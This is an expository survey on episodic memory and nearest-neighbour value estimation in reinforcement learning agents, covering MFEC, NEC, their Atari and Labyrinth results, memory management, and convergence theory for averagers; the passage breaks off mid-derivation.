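# Episodic and nonparametric memory as a check on neural generalization in agents

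## How an agent can use a record of its own experience

In research on artificial agents, an episodic memory is a store of individual past experiences that an agent consults when deciding what to do. The usual alternative is to use experience to adjust the weights of a neural network, then act on the network's output. A network outputs a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the number alone doesn't show that it is a guess. The agent can therefore check the network against a record of what happened, although the record also has gaps and faults.

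### Values in a corridor

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards rather than labelled correct answers. For example, suppose an agent starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a door at each end. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are a step left and a step right. It earns a *reward* of 2 for leaving through the left door, 10 for leaving through the right door, and 0 for every other step. An *episode* runs from the start until the agent leaves. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always go right".

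The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = \sum_{T=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the right door takes three steps and returns $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. Walking straight to the left door returns $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$.

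The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. Under "always go right", $Q(3,\text{right})$ is 8.1. $Q(3,\text{left})$ is 6.56, because an agent that steps left once and then turns round still reaches the good door, but two steps later. Under "always go left", $Q(3,\text{left})$ is 1.62. An agent that had the correct values for the best policy would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the higher value on each square.

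One way to learn these values is to finish the episode and write down the return that followed each step. Q-learning, a standard method, does not wait that long. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket compares the old estimate with a target, and the target contains another estimate, the value of the best action in the next state. Updating one estimate from another in this way is *bootstrapping*. It lets an agent learn from single steps, but news travels slowly. The first time the agent leaves by the right door, only the value at square 5 changes. Square 4 learns of the reward on a later visit, and so on back down the corridor.

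### Why a network can be wrong where it has no data

Five squares fit in a table. The screens of a video game do not, so the deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network whose weights $\theta$ produce a value for every action in any state. As Ramani sets it out, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

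Here $D$ is a collection of recorded transitions and $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the same network. $Q(s,a;\theta)$ appears only for state-action pairs in the record, but the maximum runs over all actions in the next state, whether or not the agent ever tried them.

Suppose the record holds a single walk from square 3 out through the left door, so the agent has never stepped right, and the untrained output for stepping right on square 1 is 50, in a corridor where no return can exceed 10. The transition from square 2 to square 1 then has the target $0.9 \times 50 = 45$, and the transition from square 3 to square 2 has a target of at least $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. The agent actually took both of those steps and observed returns of 1.8 and 1.62, but the arbitrary output for a step it never took has overwritten their estimates.

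No term in the loss pushes the 50 down. It can change only as a side effect of other updates, because all outputs share weights, and it may well rise along with the neighbouring values. Ramani notes that updates of this kind can oscillate or diverge, since the network generates its own targets. To counter this, the DQN trains on randomly drawn past transitions and refreshes the copy $\hat{Q}$ only every 10,000 iterations. These measures make training more stable but don't supply the missing observation.

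An agent that is still walking the corridor will soon correct the inflated value, because that value leads it to step right from square 1 and find out what follows. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, so it never gets that correction. And if the overvalued action does damage, an agent that can try it gets the correction only after the damage is done.

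### Parametric and nonparametric learning

A neural network is a *parametric* learner. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) defines a parametric algorithm as one that learns a function from inputs to outputs, typically with a fixed number of parameters, instead of storing each data point. A *nonparametric* algorithm stores each experience with its own coordinates, so the number of parameters may grow with the data. The paper's example is nearest neighbours, which answers a query by finding the closest stored cases and combining their outcomes.

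After the single leftward walk in the corridor, a table of returns holds 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for stepping left on squares 3, 2 and 1. A nearest-neighbour estimate that averages those entries always stays between 1.62 and 2, so it cannot produce the runaway value of 45. But the table has no entry for stepping right, so an agent that follows it will keep leaving by the poor door unless something makes it explore.

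Jain and Lindsey (2018), in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, measured a similar trade-off in image recognition. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a parametric network and a hybrid of the two on half of the ten handwritten-digit classes in MNIST, then showed them examples of the other half. The nearest-neighbour classifier learned the new classes fastest, and the hybrid kept some of that advantage. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the parametric network failed to learn the enlarged set of classes even after 500 passes through the data. But when all three trained from scratch on a thousand images, the network started slowly and ended ahead of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The hybrid relied on its stored neighbours early in training and increasingly on its network later.

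In practice, the two kinds of learner often overlap. To compare a new screen with old ones, an agent needs a function, the *embedding*, that turns each observation into a vector, the *key*. In many systems, including Jain and Lindsey's, the embedding is a trained network. The stored outcomes are facts, but the agent still relies on a neural estimate of which past cases resemble the present one.

### Four things that go by the name of memory

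The term "episodic memory" comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who meant more by it than any current agent has. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, traces the concept from 1972, when it distinguished memory for personally experienced events from memory for general facts. By 1983 Tulving had decided that the classic experiments, in which people learn lists of words, had never tested episodic memory. Experimenters asked people what they remembered but hardly ever where or when it happened, and they took a correct answer as proof of conscious recollection. In Tulving's later account, the essential elements of episodic memory are a self, a sense of subjective time, and the awareness of reliving a past event. Tulving thought it was probably unique to humans.

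Engineers borrowed the term "episodic memory" and use it more loosely. Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues (2020), in *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory*, observe that in deep reinforcement learning it often refers to saved internal activations of a network, from which nobody can reconstruct what the agent experienced. Such activations are closer to *working memory*, the information an agent carries from one step to the next within an episode. They help when the current observation leaves something out, such as a signpost the agent passed a minute ago, but they don't keep past experiences as separate items that one could look up and compare.

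Another related record is the *replay buffer*, the collection $D$ in the DQN's loss. It holds individual experiences and is important for training. Kumaran and colleagues report that switching replay off cut the DQN's performance to at most about 30% of its normal level. But the buffer is used only to adjust the weights, so deleting it after training would not change the agent's behavior. An agent that looks up its values in a table, by contrast, could not act without the table. The subject here is limited to stores like this table, which the agent consults when it makes a decision.

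Whether an agent looks up its stored experiences or replays them for training affects how it learns. Zeng and colleagues, in *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning*, compared a controller that looks up stored returns, a DQN with replay, and a DQN that uses each experience once and discards it. According to *Why might animals remember?*, a review in comparative psychology, the lookup controller learned from the fewest experiences but explored less and tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions, so replay did better in the long run.

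### The origin in neuroscience

The idea that a learner needs both a slow network and a fast record came from the study of amnesia. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described the patient HM, whose surgery had removed large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue. HM kept their intellect and older memories, but could barely form new ones and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) drew on this case and on animal experiments with the same pattern. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience left performance at chance, while later damage left much of the memory in place, so something about how the memory was stored had changed in the meantime.

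Their explanation is *complementary learning systems* theory. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly. The neocortex changes a little each time the hippocampus reinstates one of them, and gradually learns the structure that many experiences share. The theory's reason for this slow learning comes from artificial networks, where large weight changes made to fit one new item can severely disrupt what the network already encodes, a failure known as catastrophic interference. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place after that single encounter, without disrupting everything it has learned about less dangerous animals. Their 2016 revision makes the division between the two systems less strict, since the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already holds, and the hippocampus can support some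 generalisation by linking related memories.

*Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, by Lengyel and Dayan (2007), proposed episodic control as a third system for choosing actions, alongside the two that neuroscientists already distinguished, planning and habit. Planning searches a learned model of the world, while habit relies on values learned by bootstrapping. An episodic controller that receives a larger reward than expected stores the sequence of states and actions that led to it. When the controller next encounters a state from a stored sequence, it repeats the action it took there. If several sequences apply, it follows the one with the highest reward.

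Such a rule ignores most of the information in experience, but it can still outperform habit and planning when experience is scarce. Habit needs many repetitions before its value estimates are useful. Planning uses data efficiently, but searching a deep tree of possibilities strains working memory and introduces errors. These errors do the most harm early on, when all actions look nearly equal in value and a small error can change which one looks best. Lengyel and Dayan simulated this in randomly generated decision trees. The episodic controller beat an error-prone planner when experience was scarce, and its lead lasted longer as they raised the number of branches from two to four. With more experience, the episodic controller barely improved, and the planner overtook it.

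The result depends on how error-prone the planner is, and Lengyel and Dayan set that level by hand, a choice they admit is arbitrary. In the same simulations, an error-free planner achieves the best possible performance. Their finding is useful, but it shows only that a crude record can beat a better method that is carried out badly, not that records are better in general. They also set aside the method engineers later adopted, which recalls many similar episodes and weights them by distance. They considered it psychologically implausible and classed it as a way of building general knowledge out of episodes.

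Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw reviewed the links between episodic memory and reinforcement learning in 2017. *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus* (Iyer, 2025) cites them for the point that running averages cannot support decisions based on one or a few episodes. Iyer adds that few behavioural experiments have combined the two kinds of learning trial by trial, so how people divide decisions between them is still partly conjecture. Engineering work developed separately, starting with *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016), which applied the lookup of past returns to video games.

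### Four uses of a record, and three claims about it

A record can act as a check in four ways, and the corridor example illustrates all four. First, it can *supply the value*, so that the agent acts on past returns and the network at most computes the keys.

It can *correct* a value that the network has computed. The network puts stepping left on square 2 at 45 and the record has 1.8, so the agent moves the estimate towards the record. How far to move it is a real question. The 1.8 reflects what the agent did next on that occasion, which was to leave by the poor door. An agent that turned round and made for the good one would get 5.9. In a corridor without chance events, an observed return is a floor under the best achievable value, and a correction that treats the floor as the truth makes the agent too pessimistic. (Jain and Lindsey's game-playing agent runs the correction the other way: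 the neighbours give a first estimate and the network adjusts it.)

The agent can use its record to *restrict* which actions it considers. If it may choose only actions with a nearby precedent, the maximum for square 1 no longer includes stepping right, with its value of 50, and the target for square 2 falls back to 1.8. The same rule also excludes the right-hand door.

The agent can also give the retrieved cases to the network as *context*, which is extra input alongside the current observation. Agents built on language models do this with written accounts of earlier tasks. The network still makes the decision and may use the cases well, badly or not at all, so the limits that come from averaging or restricting no longer apply.

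Advocates of these designs tend to conflate several claims. One is that a record gives *better estimates* of the returns that follow, and therefore higher reward. Another is that it makes behaviour *more predictable*, so that someone with the record and the lookup rule can tell in advance what the agent will do. A design can have one of these benefits without the other. An agent that always repeats its best past sequence of actions is easy to predict but may never find a better one. A hybrid of a record and a neural network may earn more reward than a network alone and be no easier to predict.

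The remaining claim is that people can audit the decisions by tracing each one to the experiences behind it. Murphy and colleagues make a similar claim, arguing that an agent with a true episodic memory could explain its actions in specific circumstances. When the agent uses a plain average of stored returns, the trace shows exactly which cases and outcomes produced the number, but not why a trained network placed those cases near the present state in the embedding. The trace is weaker when the cases enter as context. A log can prove that the agent retrieved a case, but testing whether the case made any difference would take a further experiment, such as removing it and running the decision again.

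## Episodic control: storing returns and averaging over similar states

The most direct way to use a record is to take the value from it, so that the agent acts on past returns. Two agents from Google DeepMind established this approach. Model-Free Episodic Control (MFEC), which Blundell and colleagues built in 2016, is close to a plain lookup table. *Neural Episodic Control* (NEC; Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) kept the table but trained a network to compute its keys, and allowed the stored values to include estimates.

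### How MFEC acts and learns

MFEC keeps one table for each action. A row holds a key and a number, the highest return the agent has ever obtained after taking that action in that state. At every step of an episode, the agent

1. turns the screen $o$ into a key $s = \phi(o)$, using an embedding that stays fixed;
2. looks for exactly that key in each action's table and, if it is there, reads off the stored return;
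3. otherwise finds the $k$ nearest keys in that table and takes the plain mean of their returns;
4. takes the action with the highest result, except on about one step in 200, when it acts at random.

In symbols, the estimate for an action whose table lacks the key is

$$\widehat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

where $s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(k)}$ are the nearest stored states. The tables don't change until the episode ends. Then the agent goes back from the last step to the first, adding up rewards as it goes, and writes the return $R_t$ for each step. A new state gets a new row. For a state and action already in the table, the rule is

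$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \max\{Q(s_t,a_t),\, R_t\}$$

In the earlier corridor example, after one walk out through the left door, the table for stepping left holds 1.62, 1.8 and 2 on squares 3, 2 and 1. If in the next episode the agent steps left to square 2, turns round and leaves by the right door, it works backwards and writes 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for stepping right on squares 5, 4, 3 and 2. The initial step left on square 3 gets 6.56, which replaces the old 1.62. After this single episode, every square the agent crossed holds a value that reflects the better door, and the agent will go right from square 3 from now on.

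In a corridor without chance events, keeping the maximum return makes sense because each return is a lower bound on the best achievable value, and the highest bound is the most informative. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (Brea, 2017) showed that in a deterministic world where only one path leads to each state, this rule learns exactly as well as prioritised sweeping, a planning method that spreads each surprising reward backwards through a learned model of the world.

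A weakness of step 3 is that it does not check how near the nearest neighbours are. If the agent has rarely tried an action in this part of the game, MFEC still produces an estimate, much as a network would, by averaging returns from distant states. Pinto (2020), in *Model-Free Episodic Control with Online State Aggregation*, suspects that this is how MFEC explores with so few random moves, since those returns can make an unfamiliar action look worth trying. MFEC can therefore be wrong about a new state, even though its estimate always stays within the range of returns it has collected.

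### What NEC changed

NEC passes the screen through the same kind of convolutional network as the DQN, and the output is a key $h$. Each action has its own *differentiable neural dictionary*, a growing list of keys $h_i$ and values $v_i$. The estimate is a weighted average:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{k(h,h_i)}{\sum_j k(h,h_j)}, \qquad k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + \delta}$$

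The sum runs over the 50 nearest keys, and $\delta$ is 0.001. The function $k$, called the *kernel*, turns a distance into a weight.

Suppose an action has three stored neighbours at squared distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, with values of 10, 4 and 0. Their kernel weights are about 9.9, 2.5 and 1.0, so the nearest neighbour gets 74% of the total weight and the estimate is about 8.1. A plain mean, as in MFEC, gives 4.7. If a rival action is estimated at 6, a greedy agent would choose the first action under kernel weighting and the rival under the plain mean.

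The constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero and caps the weight of an exact match at 1,000. If the other 49 neighbours are all at a squared distance of 0.1, their combined weight is about 485, so they account for about a third of the total weight in the estimate. MFEC would have returned the exact match alone. Pritzel and colleagues wanted a kernel that falls off slowly, because a Gaussian one would put nearly all the weight on a single memory whenever every neighbour was far away.

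The bigger departure lies in what NEC stores. MFEC writes the whole return, while NEC writes an *N-step value*:

$$Q^{(N)}(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1} + \gamma^N \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+N},a')$$

With $N = 100$, the first hundred rewards are ones the agent received. The last term is bootstrapped from the highest estimate the agent finds when it looks up the state it reached after a hundred steps.

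How much of a stored value is observed reward depends on the game. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a game gave the same reward at every step forever, about 63% of the value would be observed in the first 100 steps and the remaining 37% ($0.99^{100}$) would be estimated. The value is entirely observed if the episode ends within 100 steps, which is under seven seconds of play, and entirely estimated if the only reward comes after 150 steps.

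When the agent meets exactly the same key again, it moves the stored value much of the way towards the new N-step value. Meanwhile, gradient descent on samples from a replay buffer slowly adjusts the network, the keys and the values together. Because the lookup is differentiable, the error in an estimate can pass back through it and into the embedding. A high return therefore affects the next decision almost at once, while the embedding that determines which screens count as similar changes gradually.

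The difference between the agents matters when the memory is used as a check. An MFEC entry is a return the agent actually received, while an NEC entry is a running estimate that started from up to a hundred real rewards, so it is at best a loose record of what happened.

### Results on Atari and Labyrinth

Blundell and colleagues tested MFEC on five Atari games and on Labyrinth, a set of first-person, three-dimensional mazes. The Atari games had no randomness beyond a choice of thirty starting states, so the agent often returned to states that were identical down to the pixel. The share of exact matches was about 10% in Frostbite and River Raid, 45% in Space Invaders, 50% in Ms. Pac-Man and 60% in Q*bert. MFEC initially learned faster than the algorithms it was compared with in all five games, but one could fairly object that it had memorised the openings.

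Labyrinth is the better test of generalisation because the agent starts at a random place facing a random direction, and fewer than 0.1% of its lookups found an exact match. In a level where the agent collects apples and avoids lemons, MFEC needed fewer than 3 million frames to perform as well as A3C, which trains a policy network directly, did after more than 40 million steps. In a maze with one apple, three lemons and coloured signs at the junctions, MFEC learned to score above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, and A3C never did. In the simplest level, which has only apples, A3C caught up and eventually gathered them more efficiently than MFEC. Averaging over more neighbours made a large difference in Labyrinth, but in Atari it raised the score only in Q*bert. This suggests MFEC was generalising in the mazes and mostly remembering in the arcade games.

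Pritzel and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 57 Atari games. One of the methods they compared was DQN with prioritised replay, which trains more often on the transitions it can learn most from. The table gives each method's median human-normalised score across games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Frames | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | MFEC | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
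| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

NEC's early lead is very large, but how long it lasts depends on whether scores are averaged across games by median or mean. By median, prioritised replay passes NEC somewhere between 20 and 40 million frames (40 million is about 185 hours of play). By mean, prioritised replay is already ahead at 20 million frames, by 165% to 122%, and at 40 million all five network-only agents in the comparison, including plain DQN, have passed NEC. The median better reflects a typical game, because a few games with very high scores can dominate the mean.

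Some of NEC's lead also comes from using unclipped rewards, which has nothing to do with memory. DQN and A3C need rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1 for stable training, so they can't distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the big points come from eating a special item and then attacking the ghosts, NEC learned to do this, while the agents with clipped rewards showed little tendency to. But in Pong and Boxing, where every reward already lies within that range, NEC still learned far faster, though it didn't reach a higher final score. Pritzel and colleagues speculate that the faster learning comes from the combination of the dictionary, the N-step values and the trained embedding.

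### Choosing the embedding

MFEC computes its keys in one of two ways. A *random projection* multiplies the 7,056 pixels of a shrunken grey screen by a fixed matrix of random numbers to produce 64 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection roughly preserves distances, so two keys are close when their screens are close pixel by pixel. The alternative is a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them from it. Blundell and colleagues trained theirs on a million frames of random play and then froze it.

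In Atari the two kinds of key did about equally well, except in Frostbite, where the autoencoder was noticeably worse. A random player doesn't get far in Frostbite, so the autoencoder had probably never been trained on the screens the agent later relied on. The autoencoder did better in Labyrinth, as one would expect where lighting and wall textures change thousands of pixels without changing the right move.

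In Frostbite, the returns in the table were true, but the agent depended on a network trained on other screens to retrieve the right ones.

NEC trains its embedding on reward, which earlier nearest-neighbour methods in reinforcement learning had not done. In Pong, the return depends mostly on the few pixels that show the ball, and a random projection can't give them extra weight. After 10 million frames, NEC scored 20.4 in Pong and MFEC with random projections scored −20.0, close to the best and worst possible scores. In *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Na, Seo and Moon (2024) also argue that keys made by random projection ignore which features affect the return, so only near-identical states can be matched safely.

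Random keys can work better than that Pong score suggests. In *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means*, Agostinelli, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) got 18.6 in Pong from MFEC with random projections, using keys of 128 numbers, NEC's kernel and about 20 million frames. In *Random Projection in Neural Episodic Control*, Nishio and Yamane (2019) replaced the last trained layer of NEC's embedding with a fixed random projection and saw higher scores in four of five games, though with only three runs per game. They attribute this to the agent having fewer weights to learn. The convolutional layers beneath were still trained on reward, so the result shows that less of the embedding needs learning than NEC assumed, not that learned keys are useless.

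Later work has continued to adjust the similarity measure. *Relating Hopfield Networks to Episodic Control* treats NEC's dictionary as an associative memory and reports better performance when the kernel uses Manhattan distance (the sum of the differences along each coordinate) instead of straight-line distance. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add prior knowledge to each state's description.

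### Why slower learners overtake

Blundell and colleagues offer two reasons why networks eventually beat MFEC. First, as the agent improves, its episodes get longer, so each one adds proportionally less that is new. Second, a network can generalise non-locally. If it learns to dodge a projectile on one level, the same weights may work on a level it has never reached, whereas averaging over neighbours helps only near states already in the table.

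Brea identifies a third reason, which is that MFEC never combines experience from different episodes. An agent might reach a junction from the north in one episode and go on to a poor exit, and reach it from the west in another and go on to a good exit. The northern road also leads to the good exit, but MFEC keeps that road at the value of the poor exit until a single episode takes the whole route. In a maze with random starting points, Brea found that episodic control began well but soon fell behind Q-learning with an exploration bonus. Prioritised sweeping was close to optimal, even in a version that discarded its model of the maze after every episode. NEC's bootstrapping lets it combine episodes to some extent, because the value at the hundredth step can come from another episode.

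Capacity may also matter. Nishio and Yamane attribute NEC's weaker long-run results to a dictionary that is too small. Pinto noticed that MFEC's best scores in a game were far above its average scores, as if it kept finding good sequences and then failing to repeat them. These explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments separates them.

NEC has since lost its early lead, so slow early learning by networks on Atari is no longer a reason to look values up. The usual test of fast learning is now Atari 100k, which allows 400,000 frames on each of 26 games. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports medians of 29% for an improved descendant of the DQN and 42% for SPR, another value network. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports higher medians for agents that train inside a learned simulation of the game, with 49% for DreamerV3 and 58% for STORM. NEC had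 16.7% after a million frames. It was tested on a different and larger set of 57 games, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the newer agents had less than half the data. More recently, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) describes MeanQ-BBF, an ensemble agent that beats the already strong Scaled BBF on the same budget.

### What one lucky draw does to a maximum

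The maximum rule depends on the environment being deterministic. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2, and another gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average, half as much as the safe action. But the first time it yields 10, MFEC stores that value, and later returns of 0 cannot lower it. The probability of at least one win in 20 tries is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. An agent that rarely explores may take a long time to make those 20 tries, because after an early loss the gamble's stored value is 0 and the agent tries it again only when exploring. After a win, the agent chooses the gamble every time. This keeps the entry in use, so a rule that discards unused entries will not remove it either.

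In a long episode, the table keeps the return from the luckiest run that ever followed a given step. Blundell and colleagues say that their agent would seek risk in a random environment. They also tried storing the latest return instead of the maximum. This did worse in preliminary experiments, but those experiments used deterministic transitions and rewards, the conditions in which keeping the maximum works best.

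In *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, Le, George and colleagues (2021) tested both agents on noisy versions of three small control problems. Some versions added random noise to the reward or flipped its sign a fifth of the time. In others, half the agent's observations showed no change even when the state had changed. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, MFEC learned quickly but stopped improving before it solved the task. On the harder problems, MFEC and NEC failed to learn, while the DQN learned slowly. Le and colleagues' own agent uses a rule that averages the returns it writes. In noisy Cart Pole, this rule's estimate of the starting state's value converged on the true value, while the estimate from MFEC's rule stayed too high.

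NEC fails even though it doesn't keep the maximum. Averaging removes one bias, but the agent still has to recognise the state it is in, and noise in the observations disrupts the match. *Perceptual aliasing*, where two different situations produce nearly the same key, can make value estimates too optimistic again, even in a deterministic game. For example, a still frame doesn't show which way an object is moving, so if two situations share a frame, a table that keeps the maximum stores the better outcome for both. Hybrids that pair a remembered maximum with a value network have the same problem. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of simulated soldiers that overvalue a hopeless position because they match it to past victories.

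### Forgetting, merging and stale keys

In Atari, MFEC stores up to a million entries per action and NEC up to half a million. When a table is full, both methods discard the entry that has gone longest without use. This is a reasonable way to save space, but it is a problem for a safety check because it discards memories of rare situations first, including rare disasters.

Agostinelli and colleagues compared several alternatives, including keeping the entries with the highest returns. For MFEC in Cart Pole, this worked well with 50 entries per action but badly with 10,000, where it scored 65, compared with 325 for discarding the least recently used entries. A memory of only high-return entries gives the agent little information for identifying bad actions. *Learning From Failures* (2026) describes the same bias in episodic memories generally, which favour high-value sequences and neglect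 the many short failures of early training.

Another option is to merge entries. In *online k-means*, once the memory is full, a new state $s$ with return $R$ joins the nearest cluster, which has centre $c_i$, value $Q_i$ and count $n_i$:

$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + \frac{s - c_i}{n_i+1}, \qquad Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \frac{R - Q_i}{n_i+1}$$

The count then goes up by one. As the counts rise, each new state moves its centre less, so the memory continues to reflect mostly what the agent did early on. Agostinelli and colleagues' *dynamic* version subtracts $1/N$ from every count after each write, where $N$ is the size of the memory. If a cluster stops receiving new states, its count falls, and once the count reaches zero, the next state assigned to the cluster replaces it.

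Dynamic clustering raised scores substantially when memories were small. With 50 entries per action in Cart Pole, NEC scored 326 with clustering and 161 without. In Ms. Pac-Man with 10,000 entries, clustering raised MFEC's score from 2,660 to 4,143. With 100,000 entries, clustering scored lower than the old rule, 2,862 against 5,245 in Ms. Pac-Man and 1,140 against 4,930 in Q*bert. Agostinelli and colleagues suspect aliasing, because merging loses the distinction between screens that differ by a few important pixels.

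Pinto tried to guard against this by merging a new entry into its neighbour only if both the keys and the returns are close. In six Atari games, the most cautious setting did little harm to average scores and even improved them in Frostbite, but any merging lowered the best scores in Q*bert and Space Invaders. River Raid scrolls continuously, so hardly any two screens are alike and merging saved little memory. Merging also has a drawback that scores don't measure, because a merged entry blends several events and can't be traced to any one of them.

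Training the embedding also makes stored keys go stale. Each key in NEC's dictionary comes from the network as it was when the agent wrote the entry. As training changes the network, the same screen gets a different key, and the agent no longer looks where the old entry is stored. NEC limits the damage by changing the network slowly and adjusting stored keys along with it. Na and colleagues store the raw state beside each key and recompute the keys whenever the embedding changes, and Zhao and colleagues do the same. This fixes the problem and takes little memory when a state is a short list of coordinates. For Atari it would mean keeping the screens, at about 28 kilobytes each by Blundell and colleagues' count, and avoiding that storage was one reason to use keys. A larger memory can also make staleness worse, as Le and colleagues found in tests with their own agent, where too big a store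 slowed the replacement of outdated keys by better ones.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Keeping one table per action works for a joystick but not for a robot that can set a motor to any value between −1 and 1. *Continuous Episodic Control* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a single table whose rows hold a state, the action taken there and the return that followed. If a new state lies farther than a set distance from every stored state, the agent adds a row. If it lies closer, the new experience replaces its nearest neighbour only if the new return is higher. Each small region of the state space therefore keeps the best action the agent has found there.

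To act, the agent finds the nearest stored states, drops any that are too far away, and picks one of their actions at random, with probability

$$p(a_i) = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

where $v_i$ is the stored return and $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours high ones. With $\tau = 0.1$ and two neighbours worth 1.0 and 0.9, it copies the better one 73% of the time. During training it sometimes adds a little noise to the chosen action, which is how it discovers actions that are not in the table. In evaluation it copies its closest neighbour. Picking one action is wiser than averaging them, because if one neighbour passed an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average goes straight into it.

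Yang and colleagues compared the method with SAC, a standard network-based agent for continuous control, and with EMAC, which uses a memory to train a network. The lookup agent learned faster than both in four navigation tasks that give a reward only at the goal. The researchers also plotted the values each agent assigned to every position in one of these tasks, a U-shaped maze. Early in training, SAC's values were extremely high across the whole maze because of its random initial weights, while the lookup agent's were moderate and highest near the goal.

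The advantage was smaller when a robot arm had to reach for a point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of narrow passages, which an agent needs to get through only once to remember. The method keeps the higher return when two experiences compete for a place, so, like MFEC, it can overestimate values after lucky outcomes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn the best policy in a random environment. Another method, Nearest Neighbor Actor-Critic (2021), has a nearest-neighbour module that can either replace a value network or supplement it, according to *SAVGO* (2026).

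## What distance to past cases can guarantee

MFEC and NEC average over the nearest cases in memory, however far away those are. Their scores show that this often works, but they don't show when an agent can rely on it. Theoretical work that began two decades before either agent partly answers that question. It proves that averages over stored cases can't diverge the way a network's estimates can, and it uses the distance to those cases to bound an estimate's error.

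### Why averages are stable

The theory starts from *value iteration*, a planning method that updates every state's value in repeated rounds until the values stop changing. Each round sets a state's value to the reward for the best action plus the discounted current estimate of the value of what follows. With a table entry for every state, value iteration always converges, because each round multiplies the largest difference between two sets of values by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. It can fail to converge when there are too many states for a table and a function fitted to some of them has to estimate the values of the rest.

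Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that the method still converges for a class of functions that includes nearest-neighbour averages. Lizotte, in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation*, defines these *averagers* as functions that compute each estimate from the stored values $v_j$ by

$$\hat{v}_i = \sum_j m_{ij} v_j, \qquad m_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j m_{ij} \le 1$$

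In a nearest-neighbour average the weights sum to 1, so the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest values in the sum. For the same reason, if two sets of stored values differ by at most 3 anywhere, their averages also differ by at most 3. Each round of value iteration shrinks such differences, and averaging can't undo that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a starting value that is 50 too high, like the arbitrary network output in the corridor, causes an error of less than 0.3 after 50 rounds.

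Ordinary linear regression has no such property, and Lizotte gives an example, due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which it fails on complete data. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads back to itself nine times in ten and otherwise to state 3, where the agent stays forever. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0. Now describe the three states by the numbers 1, 2 and 0, and estimate each value as a weight $w$ times that number. With $\gamma = 0.95$, refitting the line after a round of value iteration gives

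$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.95 \times (6 - 4 \times 0.1)}{5}\, w = 1.064\, w$$

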